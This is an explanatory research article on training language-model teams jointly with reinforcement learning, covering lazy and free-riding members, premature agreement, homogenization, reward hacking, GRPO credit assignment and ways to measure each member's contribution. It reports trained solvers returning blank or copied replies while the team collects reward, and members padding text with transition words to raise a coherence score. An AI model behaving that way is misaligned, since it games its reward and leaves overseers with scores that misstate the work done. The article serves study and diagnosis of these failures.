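# Lazy agents, free-riding and premature agreement in language-model teams trained together

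## How language models are trained as a team

A language-model team is a group of language models, or copies of one model, that work on a task together by exchanging text. Each member works from its own context, which consists of its instructions and the messages it has read so far, and most teams give each member a role. Engineers build teams to divide long jobs, check one attempt against another, or finish sooner by working in parallel. Some teams are very large. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that OpenAI ran around 10,000 members at once in the group that produced its claimed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem.

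Designers of most early teams took finished models and used only prompts to tell each one how to behave. Joint training also updates the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output, using episodes in which the members worked together. The practice is new. Nearly all the methods surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) date from a period of about 18 months ending in spring 2026.

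A team trained this way has the known problems of reinforcement learning and some of its own. One member may stop contributing. The members may agree before any of them has tested the answer, or come to reason so similarly that they all make the same mistake. Like a single model, the team may also raise its score without doing the task, but it has more members that can take part in this.

### Three forms of team

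In the simplest form, a planner and a solver take turns. The planner breaks the problem into steps and responds to the solver's output, while the solver carries out the steps and gives the final answer. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained such a pair on mathematics problems. Because the solver reads everything the planner wrote, it can copy whatever the planner has worked out.

In a discussion team, several members answer the same question. *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a team in which each member first answers alone, then reads all the answers so far and writes a new one, for a fixed number of turns. A verifier, a separate model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores the answers at every turn. A member's reward combines the score for its own current answer with the average score of everyone's later answers, so helping the others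 can also raise its reward. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed turns. Its members are equal copies of one model, and each decides when to work alone, send a message or read one.

The third form puts a coordinator over a set of workers. Zarov and colleagues call theirs a CEO. It plans an organisation, hires up to eight specialists with roles such as "Data Engineer", decides which tools each may use, and can fire them. All of them share files and a message board. Every member of their system is trained, but other developers train only the coordinator. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter coordinator that hands subtasks to a pool of larger, ready-made models. Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 also learned to coordinate while its workers stayed frozen, and that its developers cited instability and the difficulty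 of telling who deserved credit. Although frozen workers cannot learn to be idle, the coordinator can still learn to give them nothing to do.

There is more evidence on some of these forms than on others. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, 31 study teams with a central or hierarchical controller, 8 study debates and 4 study swarms of the kind Jha and colleagues study. Zhang picked the works by hand, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

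### One set of weights or several

Team members can share a single set of weights, with the planner and solver distinguished by their role prompts, the standing instructions at the top of each one's context. For single exchanges, Wan and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model in alternation, freezing one while they updated the other. For longer conversations, they used one set of weights with two role prompts, which avoided swapping models in and out of the processors' memory and let them train both roles at the same time.

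In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead gave each team member its own weights and updated them all from one joint reward.

Whether team members share weights affects what can go wrong later. With shared weights, an update computed from the solver's text also changes the planner, since they are the same network. Members can specialise only through their contexts, and a habit learned in one role can carry over to another. With separate weights, each member can change independently, for better or worse, and the trainer has several models to store and update.

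### What joint training adds to prompting

Liu and colleagues compared their trained pair with prompted models on two writing tasks. In the first, one member of the pair wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a detailed one. The trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward. Prompted pairs reached between 21.7% and 23.2%, whether they wrote in parallel, in sequence or after a round of discussion, and a single prompted model reached 36.7%. The gap may be this large partly because much of the reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries, which training can teach quickly and a brief prompt may not convey. On the second task, writing the introduction to a scientific paper, the trained pair reached 93.1% and a prompted pair writing in sequence reached 87.7%. None of the baselines were trained for these tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of training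 the models together from the benefit of training them at all.

Zarov and colleagues trained a model that did better as an organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average. When they put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organisation, each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of 16. Evidently, giving a capable model a message board and other members to work with is not enough to make it work well in a team. The trained model's gain overstates the benefit of teamwork, though, because a single member that could use as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of it.

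An intermediate option is to train one member while its partners stay fixed. Park and colleagues use a small mathematical game to argue that this is not enough. In the game, acting independently earns a higher reward at first, and collaborating earns more only once the players together have done enough of it. They fixed one player's chance of collaborating at 50, 60 or 70% and optimised the other player against it. The optimised player mostly avoided collaborating. When both players adapted to each other, they collaborated far more often. The calculation did not involve a language model, so it gives a reason to expect a benefit from joint training but little indication of its size.

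### Learning from a final score

In reinforcement learning on a final score, the team attempts a task, and a program or another model scores only the result, not the individual steps. Training then makes the text of higher-scoring attempts more probable and the text of lower-scoring attempts less probable. A rollout is one complete attempt recorded for training, and a team reward is a single score given to every member.

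A raw score means little until one knows how hard the task was. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), handles this by training a second model to predict the score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which needs no second model of that kind. It samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other. For rollout *i* with score *Rᵢ*, the advantage is

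*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Every token in the rollout receives this one number. Training makes those tokens more likely in their context if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose a planner and a solver attempt one problem four times and score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the team version, every token that *either* member wrote receives its rollout's advantage. The four attempts might have gone like this:

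| Rollout | Planner | Solver | Team score | Advantage for every token of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a sound plan | Carries it out correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Works out the whole answer itself | Returns a near-empty reply | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Misreads the problem | Works carefully from the wrong plan | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Gives a sound plan | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | −1 |

Training makes the solver's useless, near-empty reply in rollout 2 more likely and its careful work in rollout 3 less likely. It also makes the planner's sound plan in rollout 4 less likely.

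Training can still pick out useful behaviour because it averages over a great many groups. Jha and colleagues rely on this when they compare eight team attempts at each problem. Behaviour that is more common in successful teams than in failed ones gets reinforced, while behaviour equally common in both roughly cancels out. Near-empty replies are therefore not reinforced overall if they turn up as often in failures as in successes. But useful work can also go unreinforced. If the planner succeeds just as often without help, successful and failed teams do not differ in how hard the solver worked, so training does not reinforce the solver's work.

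Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member or message contributed. One family of methods, counterfactual credit, estimates what the team would have scored if a member had acted differently. Plain GRPO makes no such estimate, and the longer the episode and the more members it has, the more text shares a single advantage. Zarov and colleagues apply one advantage to organisations of up to nine members on episodes lasting more than five hours.

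Two details of the formula affect what a team can learn. First, if all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every score equals the mean and training favors no rollout over another. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* therefore discards questions on which eight sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. Second, the formula divides by the standard deviation, a step Liu and colleagues leave out. Without it, the advantages in the example would be +0.5 and −0.5, which changes little. But in a group that scores 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success gets about +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. The division therefore makes a rare success count for more, along with any idle or mistaken text in it.

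### Four failures

A **lazy agent** is a team member that contributes little or nothing after training while the team still collects its reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a solver that left intermediate steps blank or copied what the planner had written. The team's score may show no sign of one member's laziness, so a tester has to measure how much that member's text changes what happens next. Free-riding is narrower. It means that a member withholds effort because others supply it or get most of the benefit. A solver that does little only because training never pushed it to work is lazy but isn't free-riding.

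**Premature agreement** occurs when members settle on one answer before their disagreement has been tested. Park and colleagues illustrate their method with three members whose opening answers the verifier scores at 0.99, 0.51 and 0.18. If the first member immediately gave way to the other two and nobody checked the working, that would be premature agreement. If the shared answer was wrong, it would also be wrong consensus. The rate of agreement cannot reveal this problem, since good discussions also end in agreement. Detecting it requires checking whether members abandon correct answers. The reward can encourage premature agreement. Jha and colleagues warn that rewarding a team for the average correctness of its members would lead them to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus, although this warning rests on reasoning about design and not on a measured result.

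Members can also fail together without communicating. In **homogenization**, their reasoning becomes so similar that they make the same mistakes. Jha and colleagues use a maze that branches three ways at each junction, with the doors listed in the same order for every member. Four copies that all tend to try the first door will walk the same corridor. Homogenization can be tracked by measuring how much members' attempts and errors overlap. If each of four members finds the exit with probability 0.3, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If all four do exactly the same thing, the chance stays at 30% despite the extra compute.

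**Reward hacking** means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The fault is in the measure, and the members may be cooperating perfectly well. Liu and colleagues, who call their measures simple approximations, judged the coherence of their pair's writing partly by counting transition words, with diminishing returns. Two members could earn that part of the reward by adding "however" and "therefore" to paragraphs that do not follow from one another, and only a check outside the reward, such as a human reader, would reveal the problem.

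### Where "lazy agent" comes from

The term "lazy agent" is older than language-model teams. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) used it for pairs of simple players moving through small mazes for a joint reward. When a single central controller learned to move both players, it often ended up with one active and the other idle. Once the first player had learned something useful, the second player disrupted it by trying new actions. This lowered the team's reward, so the second player learned to do less. The paper compares this to a two-person football team rewarded for goals, where the weaker player's shots go worse on average and that player learns to stop shooting.

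In one of the hardest mazes, players that shared all their weights did better than players with separate weights, which fell into the lazy pattern. This gives little reason to expect the same benefit in language-model teams. Sunehag and colleagues point out that players with shared weights behave identically only when they also have the same role, and a planner and a solver have different roles. Zhang and colleagues had another reason to expect less laziness in language models. Earlier research had mostly studied players that act simultaneously, whereas a planner and a solver take turns responding to each other, so an empty turn damages everything after it. The solver in ReMA still became lazy, even though it shared its weights with the planner.

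## How one member ends up doing all the work

A member may do little work because its rewards don't favor effort, or because training never reinforced its effort. A trainer can fix the first problem by changing each member's rewards, but that does little if the rewards were already right. Researchers often treat these two causes as one. Zhang, for example, lists free-riding and the lazy agent as a single failure in which one member contributes almost nothing and receives equal credit.

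### When effort does not pay

The economics paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes the incentive problem in human teams whose members produce something jointly and can each leave the work to the others. Suppose a member's effort lowers its own payoff by 0.6 and adds 1 to the team's output. The team as a whole gains 0.4 if the member works. But if two members split the output equally, the one who works receives only 0.5 of what it added and ends up 0.1 worse off.

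In general, effort that costs *c* and adds *v* is worth making for the team when *v* > *c*. For a member with share *s*, it is worth making only when *sv* > *c*. With a half share and the numbers above, a member ends up with the following:

| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Member works** | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Member idles** | 0.5 | 0 |

Idling pays better whatever the partner does. Both therefore idle and get nothing, although each would have had 0.4 if both had worked.

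A different split does not help, because each member would need a share above 0.6, and two such shares exceed the whole output. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* gives the general argument. Suppose all *n* members work at the level that is best for the team, and one of them slackens just enough to lower the output by a small amount *ε*. At the best level, the last bit of effort is worth about as much to the member as the output it produces, so the slacker gains about *ε* by withholding it. Its pay must fall by at least that much to deter it. The same holds for every other member, so a drop of *ε* in output must lower their combined pay by about *nε*. But if the members divide the whole output among themselves, their combined pay falls only by *ε*.

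Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider who pays the members, so that their pay need not add up to the output. In the example, the outsider could pay each member 1 if the output reaches 2. If it falls short, the outsider could pay nobody and keep what the team produced. A member whose partner works would then lose 1 in pay by not working, and save only 0.6 in effort. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that such contracts do not generally produce the best level of effort when the members dislike risk.

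*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies the economists' term to language models. Unlike wages in a firm, a reward in training is only a number, so the trainer can give all of it to every member without spending more. A member that receives the full reward of 1 gains 0.4 by working, the same as the team gains. If the trainer also doesn't penalize members for the text they write, effort doesn't reduce a member's own reward, so no member has a motive to free-ride.

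The motive to free-ride can return if the trainer splits the reward, or penalizes a member for its own length or errors. Wan and colleagues saw something like this in a version of ReMA, their planner-and-solver pair. The planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it more simply, or pass it on with an empty instruction. Its reward depended on the solver's accuracy and on whether its own output followed a required format. When both members had 1 billion parameters, the planner quickly settled on the empty instruction. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. Wan and colleagues concluded that the small planner was avoiding format penalties. It may also have been too weak to write a useful plan, in which case the empty instruction did the team little harm.

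### When nobody gains by idling

Even when every member receives the full team reward and working carries no individual penalty, a member can still fall idle because of how the team learns. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes this to the same cause that Sunehag and colleagues found in their mazes, where one player's exploration disturbed what the other had already learned.

Suppose a planner can bring the team to 70% accuracy by itself. Early in training, the solver's attempts to help introduce mistakes and lower accuracy to 65%. Training then makes those attempts rarer, so the solver stops contributing before it has had enough practice to be useful. This can happen even if a practised solver would have raised accuracy to 80% and increased every member's reward.

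Noisy credit makes useful work hard to detect as well. Suppose the solver's work raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. Because each rollout only succeeds or fails, it takes about 160 rollouts with the work and 160 without it for the expected difference to be as large as its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. A long training run includes many more rollouts than that, and chance errors go in both directions, but any steady pressure toward shorter or emptier replies can still outweigh such a weak signal.

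Training on a shared team reward does not always leave one member doing all the work. Zarov and colleagues point to earlier work on the video game StarCraft, in which players trained on the team reward alone, with shared weights, matched methods that estimate individual contributions. Other researchers expect the shared reward to fail. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, describes the problem as free-riding and proposes counterfactual credit as the solution.

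### Warning signs in ReMA

The best-documented case of a lazy member is the solver in ReMA. In their main experiments, Wan and colleagues had a planner write one complete plan and the solver, a separate copy of the same model, carry it out, so each member wrote only once. They trained the pair on 7,500 competition problems and tested it on seven sets of mathematics questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained pair averaged 53.09%. A single copy averaged 50.24% without training and 50.48% after reinforcement learning.

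The pair's lead over the untrained model came from very few problems. It solved four more of the 30 problems in AIME24 and four more of the 40 in AMC23, both from American mathematics contests. It did slightly worse than the untrained model on four of the other five tests.

Wan and colleagues then had the planner and solver, which now shared weights, converse over many turns. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average gain on the seven tests was about 5%. The outcome depended heavily on the maximum number and length of turns. Under some settings the model repeated itself at great length within one turn or produced empty replies after a few turns. They suspected that a single final score gave too little guidance for such a long exchange.

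### The solver's influence disappears

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) investigated what had happened to the solver. In one of their examples, the team had to count the ways of arranging the letters of "ELLIPSE". The ReMA planner did the whole calculation, but it accounted for the repeated L and not the repeated E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver returned a blank response. The planner then declared the work finished, and the solver copied the wrong answer. In their repaired system, the planner instead asked the solver which letters were repeated. The solver found both pairs and reached the correct answer, 1,260.

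To measure laziness beyond single examples, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each step influenced the next one. A language model uses earlier text through attention, which determines how much each earlier token counts when the model computes the next. The researchers blocked all attention to one step's tokens in every layer of the model, then compared the model's probabilities for the next step with and without the block. They measured this influence as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. An influence near zero means the next step would have been much the same if the member had written nothing. High influence doesn't prove that the member did good work, because a wrong instruction can change the next step as much as a right one.

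In the untrained team, both members had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the 7B solver's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily until it was close to zero, while the planner's influence grew. The team's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, and a smaller 3B team collapsed after only 20.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the trained team with prompts alone. They told the planner to leave the final calculation to the solver, and the solver never to return a blank or trivial reply. This narrowed the gap in influence, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

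On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, Zhang and colleagues report that the untrained team scored 75.0% (375 correct answers), the ReMA-trained team 74.4% (372) and the trained team with the new prompts 75.6% (378). Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the differences are too small to show that training did harm or that the prompts helped. The fall in the solver's influence is stronger evidence of laziness.

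The first two scores may also not come from the kind of team whose influence Zhang and colleagues measured. Wan and colleagues had already reported the same two scores, 75.00 for an untrained model working alone and 74.40 for a trained pair in which each member writes only once. Across all seven tests, Zhang and colleagues' 7B table matches Wan and colleagues' to the second decimal on every untrained score and on four of the seven ReMA scores. Two separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so some of the figures probably come from the earlier experiment. If so, those figures cannot show how much blank replies during a long conversation lowered the team's score.

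### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues blame the solver's decline on a detail of the training formula. The version of GRPO that ReMA uses for conversations divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in its rollout, so that a long conversation doesn't count for more in an update than a short one.

Consider two rollouts that start from the same plan. In one, the solver replies with a blank and the conversation ends after two turns. In the other, it does real work and the conversation takes six. If the outcomes are equal, the solver's first reply receives these weights:

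| Solver's first reply | Turns in rollout | Both succeed (advantage +1) | Both fail (advantage −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Real work | 6 | +1/6 | −1/6 |

When both rollouts succeed, the blank gets three times as much weight as the real work. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let *Z* be the change a turn would make to the model's weights before the division, and *T* the number of turns, so that the actual change is *Z*/*T*. Writing S for the short rollout and L for the long one, the ratio of their effects is

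|*Z*ₛ/*T*ₛ| ÷ |*Z*ʟ/*T*ʟ| = (*T*ʟ/*T*ₛ) ÷ *κ*, where *κ* = |*Z*ʟ| ÷ |*Z*ₛ|.

In the example, *T*ʟ/*T*ₛ is 3, so the short rollout has the larger effect unless the long one's undivided change is at least three times as large as the short one's. That depends on the text of the two replies, and the theorem does not settle it. The proof also leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of an update.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion about negative advantages from the theorem. Their inequality compares only the sizes of the two changes, and the short rollout's is larger whatever its sign, so a negative advantage penalizes the shorter rollout more. When both rollouts fail, training pushes the blank reply down three times as hard as the real work, as the last column of the table shows. The paper claims that training penalizes the shorter rollout less, and that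 the bias toward short rollouts therefore holds for negative advantages too.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which weakens the explanation considerably. If blank replies and real work lead to success equally often, the advantages of each average out to zero, and dividing by two or by six leaves that average at zero. Now suppose half the rollouts are short and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half are long and succeed 40% of the time. Their average advantages are about +0.2 and −0.2 before the division, and +0.1 and −0.03 after it, so training favors the short rollouts either way. The division changes how strongly the team learns from each kind of rollout, but it does not by itself create a preference for blank ones.

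As evidence for their account, Zhang and colleagues found that rollouts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other rollouts during the first 20 training steps. We would expect this whenever a planner finishes the job alone, whether or not the division contributed. Training the team with and without the division is a better test, and they did this when they tested their repair.

### The three-part repair

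Zhang and colleagues call the repaired system Dr. MAMR ("Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right"). They first removed the division by the number of turns. In the example, the solver's first reply now has a weight of 1 in both rollouts, but the long rollout as a whole counts three times as much as the short one. The division was meant to prevent this imbalance.

Zhang and colleagues also added a bonus for influence. During training, they compare the probability of the next step with and without a given earlier step in the model's context. A single estimate is unreliable because it reflects only one wording and one continuation, so they group steps from different rollouts that express nearly the same idea and average the estimates within each group. A small model converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and steps go in the same group if the cosine similarity of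 their lists is at least 0.9 (identical directions score 1). The researchers call the measure "Shapley-inspired", after a formula from game theory that averages a player's contribution over all possible coalitions, but they average over similar steps instead.

The formula in their preprint has the wrong sign for this purpose. It defines influence as

log(probability with the step removed) − log(probability with the step visible).

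If a helpful step raises the probability of the next one from 0.1 to 0.5, the result is log 0.1 − log 0.5, or about −1.6. A step with no effect scores 0. The training formula then rescales these values and adds them to the advantage with a weight of 0.1. The rescaling preserves their order, so a step with no effect would get a higher bonus than a helpful one. The appendix repeats the formula with the same plus sign. The code may use the opposite sign, since the solver's measured influence did rise during training. Anyone implementing the method from the text would need to reverse the order of subtraction.

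The third change deals with a side effect of getting both members to talk more. In long conversations, models tend to commit to early assumptions and fail to recover from them. Zhang and colleagues first tested a remedy that needed no further training. They told ReMA's solver to discard its earlier reasoning when new instructions contradicted it, which raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on AMC23 and OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems.

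They then trained the solver to do this with a special restart marker. After a restart, they removed the solver's earlier replies from the context and checked whether the final answer became more or less probable. The restart earns +1 if removing the replies makes a correct answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases. This reward, too, has a weight of 0.1 after rescaling. Subtracting the probability with the earlier replies from the probability without them makes sense here, because the solver should gain by discarding them. The sign error in the influence bonus may come from reusing the same order of subtraction.

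Zhang and colleagues' example of a successful restart is not convincing. The task is to find the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie where two parabolas cross a circle. The solver finds all four corners correctly, restarts, and lists the same four corners again. The planner then calculates the area, and the solver copies it out. The restart corrects no mistake, and the planner still does the last part of the work.

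### Results against a single model

Zhang and colleagues compared the repaired team with ReMA and with a single model trained by ordinary GRPO. The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved on the first attempt, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Test | GRPO 7B | ReMA 7B | Dr. MAMR 7B | GRPO 14B | ReMA 14B | Dr. MAMR 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.50 | 74.40 | 78.60 | 80.60 | 79.20 | 80.40 |
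| GSM8K | 90.50 | 90.60 | 92.12 | 94.50 | 93.59 | 93.69 |
| AIME24 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 26.67 |
| AMC23 | 55.00 | 50.00 | 62.50 | 60.00 | 60.00 | 67.50 |
| Gaokao2023en | 64.60 | 57.92 | 65.20 | 64.90 | 67.53 | 69.09 |
| Minerva Math | 34.70 | 34.93 | 38.24 | 41.50 | 41.91 | 43.02 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.60 | 42.58 | 52.34 | 48.20 | 45.12 | 57.03 |
| **Average** | **55.08** | **51.97** | **58.43** | **58.05** | **57.24** | **62.49** |

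The repaired team beat the single model on average, by 3.4 percentage points at 7B and 4.4 at 14B. At 7B it was ahead on every test. At 14B it was furthest ahead on AIME24 and OlympiadBench, and slightly behind on MATH500 and GSM8K, where all the systems already did well. With a 3B model, the repaired team averaged 48.07 and the single model 45.70.

ReMA did worse on average than the trained single model but better than the untrained baseline, which averaged 50.24 at 7B and 55.41 at 14B, so training helped even with a lazy solver. Wan and colleagues had found that ReMA beat their trained single model by 2.6 points at 7B, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it lost by 3.1. Different training may explain much of this. Wan and colleagues trained their single model on MATH with another algorithm, while Zhang and colleagues used GRPO on DeepScaleR.

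The comparison with GRPO does not isolate the benefit of teamwork either. Zhang and colleagues prepared their model for restarts by fine-tuning it on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a recovery. They describe no such preparation for the single model. They also did not give the systems equal token budgets, and a team that talks for more turns has more text in which to work out an answer.

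To see which parts of the repair mattered, they trained three further versions of the 7B team, leaving out one part each time:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

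Every omission lowered every score, and leaving out the influence bonus lowered them most overall. On AIME24, the difference between 20.00% and 13.33% is only two problems out of 30, so the 4.5-point drop on OlympiadBench is better evidence that keeping the division hurts the team. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether the solver became lazy again when the division returned. It is therefore stronger evidence that the repair works than that the explanation behind it is correct.

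Zhang and colleagues also tried a more familiar fix, having a separate model score every turn. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attributed to reward hacking. Their formula, however, adds the scores to the ratio that GRPO uses to limit each update, not to the advantage. That choice may have caused the collapse, so the result is weak evidence about scoring individual turns in general.

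No independent team appears to have published a replication. Wan and colleagues saw empty replies in some multi-turn runs, which confirms that such a pair can stop exchanging useful text, but they did not measure either member's influence or test whether the division by turns was a cause.

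## Measuring what each member contributes

A trained team's score and the text its members wrote may not show which members are useful. Zhang and colleagues' attention test shows whether one member's text changes the next step, but not whether the change helps. To find that out, a tester has to run the team again under different conditions.

### Reading the logs

The tester starts with the logs because they require no extra runs. For each run, the tester records what every member wrote, who read it and what those readers did next, then counts blank replies, copied replies and suggestions that reached the final answer. If a solver returns nothing in 90% of runs, no further experiment is necessary.

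Logs are harder to interpret when a member does write something, because a useful member can appear in them very little. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which models of several sizes propose strategies and score each other's proposals. The largest model contributed through its scoring, while smaller ones solved the tasks. A count of who solved each task would have missed the largest model's contribution.

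### Removing or replacing a member

The next test is to blank one member's output, rerun the team on the same tasks and compare the success rates. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agents that Matter* on prompted teams of four to six members. Removing one member at a time was as good at identifying the key members as methods that test many combinations, and it cost 2.2 to 11.9 times less.

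A member's measured contribution depends on what replaces it. A team may not run without its coordinator, which shows that it needs a coordinator but not that this one is any good. Replacing a member with an untrained copy that has the same role prompt shows what training added to that member. Lu and colleagues tested teams with a coordinator on PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning benchmark. They found that measured importance was concentrated in a few members when they removed members, but was spread much more evenly when they kept the roles and changed the models.

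Asking a model to predict what would happen without a member costs less than rerunning the team, but on PlanCraft these predictions disagreed with the real reruns in 30 to 52% of cases. In most of those cases, the model predicted success where the team failed. Using a more capable model did not reliably improve the predictions.

### Redundant members and idle checkers

Suppose a team has two solvers and a checker, and a tester runs it in every useful combination:

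| Members taking part | Success |
|---|---|
| Solver A, solver B, checker | 75% |
| Solver A, checker | 75% |
| Solver B, checker | 75% |
| Solver A, solver B | 70% |
| Solver A alone | 70% |
| Solver B alone | 70% |
| Checker alone | 0% |

Removing either solver alone doesn't lower the team's score, so each looks worthless, but removing both leaves the team with no answers. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three members all supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing one member at a time gives each of them zero credit. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Whoever joins first adds 14 points and the others add nothing, so each member gets 14/3, or about 4.7.

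Computing an exact Shapley value requires running every combination of members, which means 32 combinations for a team of five. Removing members one at a time, then removing together all those that seemed worthless, takes fewer runs. Running each member alone also helps to tell a redundant solver from a lazy one, since the redundant solver can do the task. Failing when run alone is weaker evidence of laziness, because a solver trained only on a planner's instructions may be unable to handle a whole problem.

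The checker adds 5 points here by correcting a sixth of the solvers' mistakes. On easy tasks, where the solvers are right 98% of the time, the same checker would add only 0.3 points and look idle. A better test is to give the checker a mix of right answers and planted wrong ones, then count how many wrong answers it catches and how many right answers it makes wrong.

### How many runs are enough

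The table treats its percentages as exact, but a real test has to separate the checker's 5 points from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With independent runs, the number needed in each condition is

*n* = 2.8² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250,

or about 1,300 with a small margin. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error alone would be 6.3 points, more than the effect itself.

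Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces the number, because tasks with the same outcome in both no longer add noise. If the outcomes differ on a share *d* of tasks, the requirement becomes

*n* = 2.8² × (*d* − 0.05²) / 0.05².

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) provides a realistic value for *d*. Tran and Kiela gave 1,175 questions to a team and to a single model. The team alone answered 72 correctly, and the single model alone answered another 124, so *d* was 16.7%. At that rate, about 515 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

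Some tasks are hard every time, so thirteen runs on each of 100 tasks are not 1,300 independent runs. Running the intact team twice on the same tasks shows how often outcomes change by chance alone. Testing five members separately at the 5% level gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

### Comparing the team with a single model

A team may not be worth building even if every member contributes. A matched-budget comparison, like the one Zarov and colleagues ran, tests whether the team is worthwhile by comparing it with a single model given as many tokens, or as much time, as the whole team.

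Tran and Kiela tested four models, working alone and in five prompted team designs, on two sets of questions that require chaining several facts together. They gave the single model and the team the same total limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The table shows average accuracy for three of the designs. In the sequential team, workers carry out a planner's steps in turn. In the debate, two members criticize each other's answers, and in the ensemble, a judge picks among independent answers.

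| Thinking-token cap | Single model | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither arrangement produced useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens up, the single model led on average, but its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. Debate sometimes did better, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one question set with a cap of 5,000 tokens, where debate reached 47.0% and the single model 41.9%. Prompting the single model to work through the question's ambiguities first raised its score to 45.5% under the same cap, closing most of that gap.

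Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that members' messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context they derive from, which the single model could read in full. This assumes that the single model uses its context well. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team did clearly better than the single model.

A team and a single model can also use different numbers of tokens under the same cap. Under the 1,000-token cap, on questions both got right, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 217 visible thinking tokens alone and 483 as a sequential team. The single model won that comparison despite writing less, but where a team wins, its extra tokens could explain the win. A tester should therefore record the tokens each side used, including the prompts and messages that members reread, which Tran and Kiela did not count in their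 budget.

The comparison also depends on how the single model uses its tokens. In a clinical prediction task, *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that sampling one model repeatedly used about 19,000 tokens per patient note and barely improved on a single pass, which used 1,900. Several structured teams made meaningful gains with 17,000 to 20,000 tokens. A fair comparison should try both longer reasoning and repeated sampling for the single model, and use whichever works better.

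Dividing the score by the tokens used can favor a single model over a team even if no budget would get the model to the team's score. For example, a model that scores 60% with 1,000 tokens has a better ratio than a team that scores 75% with 2,000. *CuriousTogether* (2026) used this ratio and found single models most efficient at question answering and teams most efficient at story writing.

### A trained coordinator against one worker

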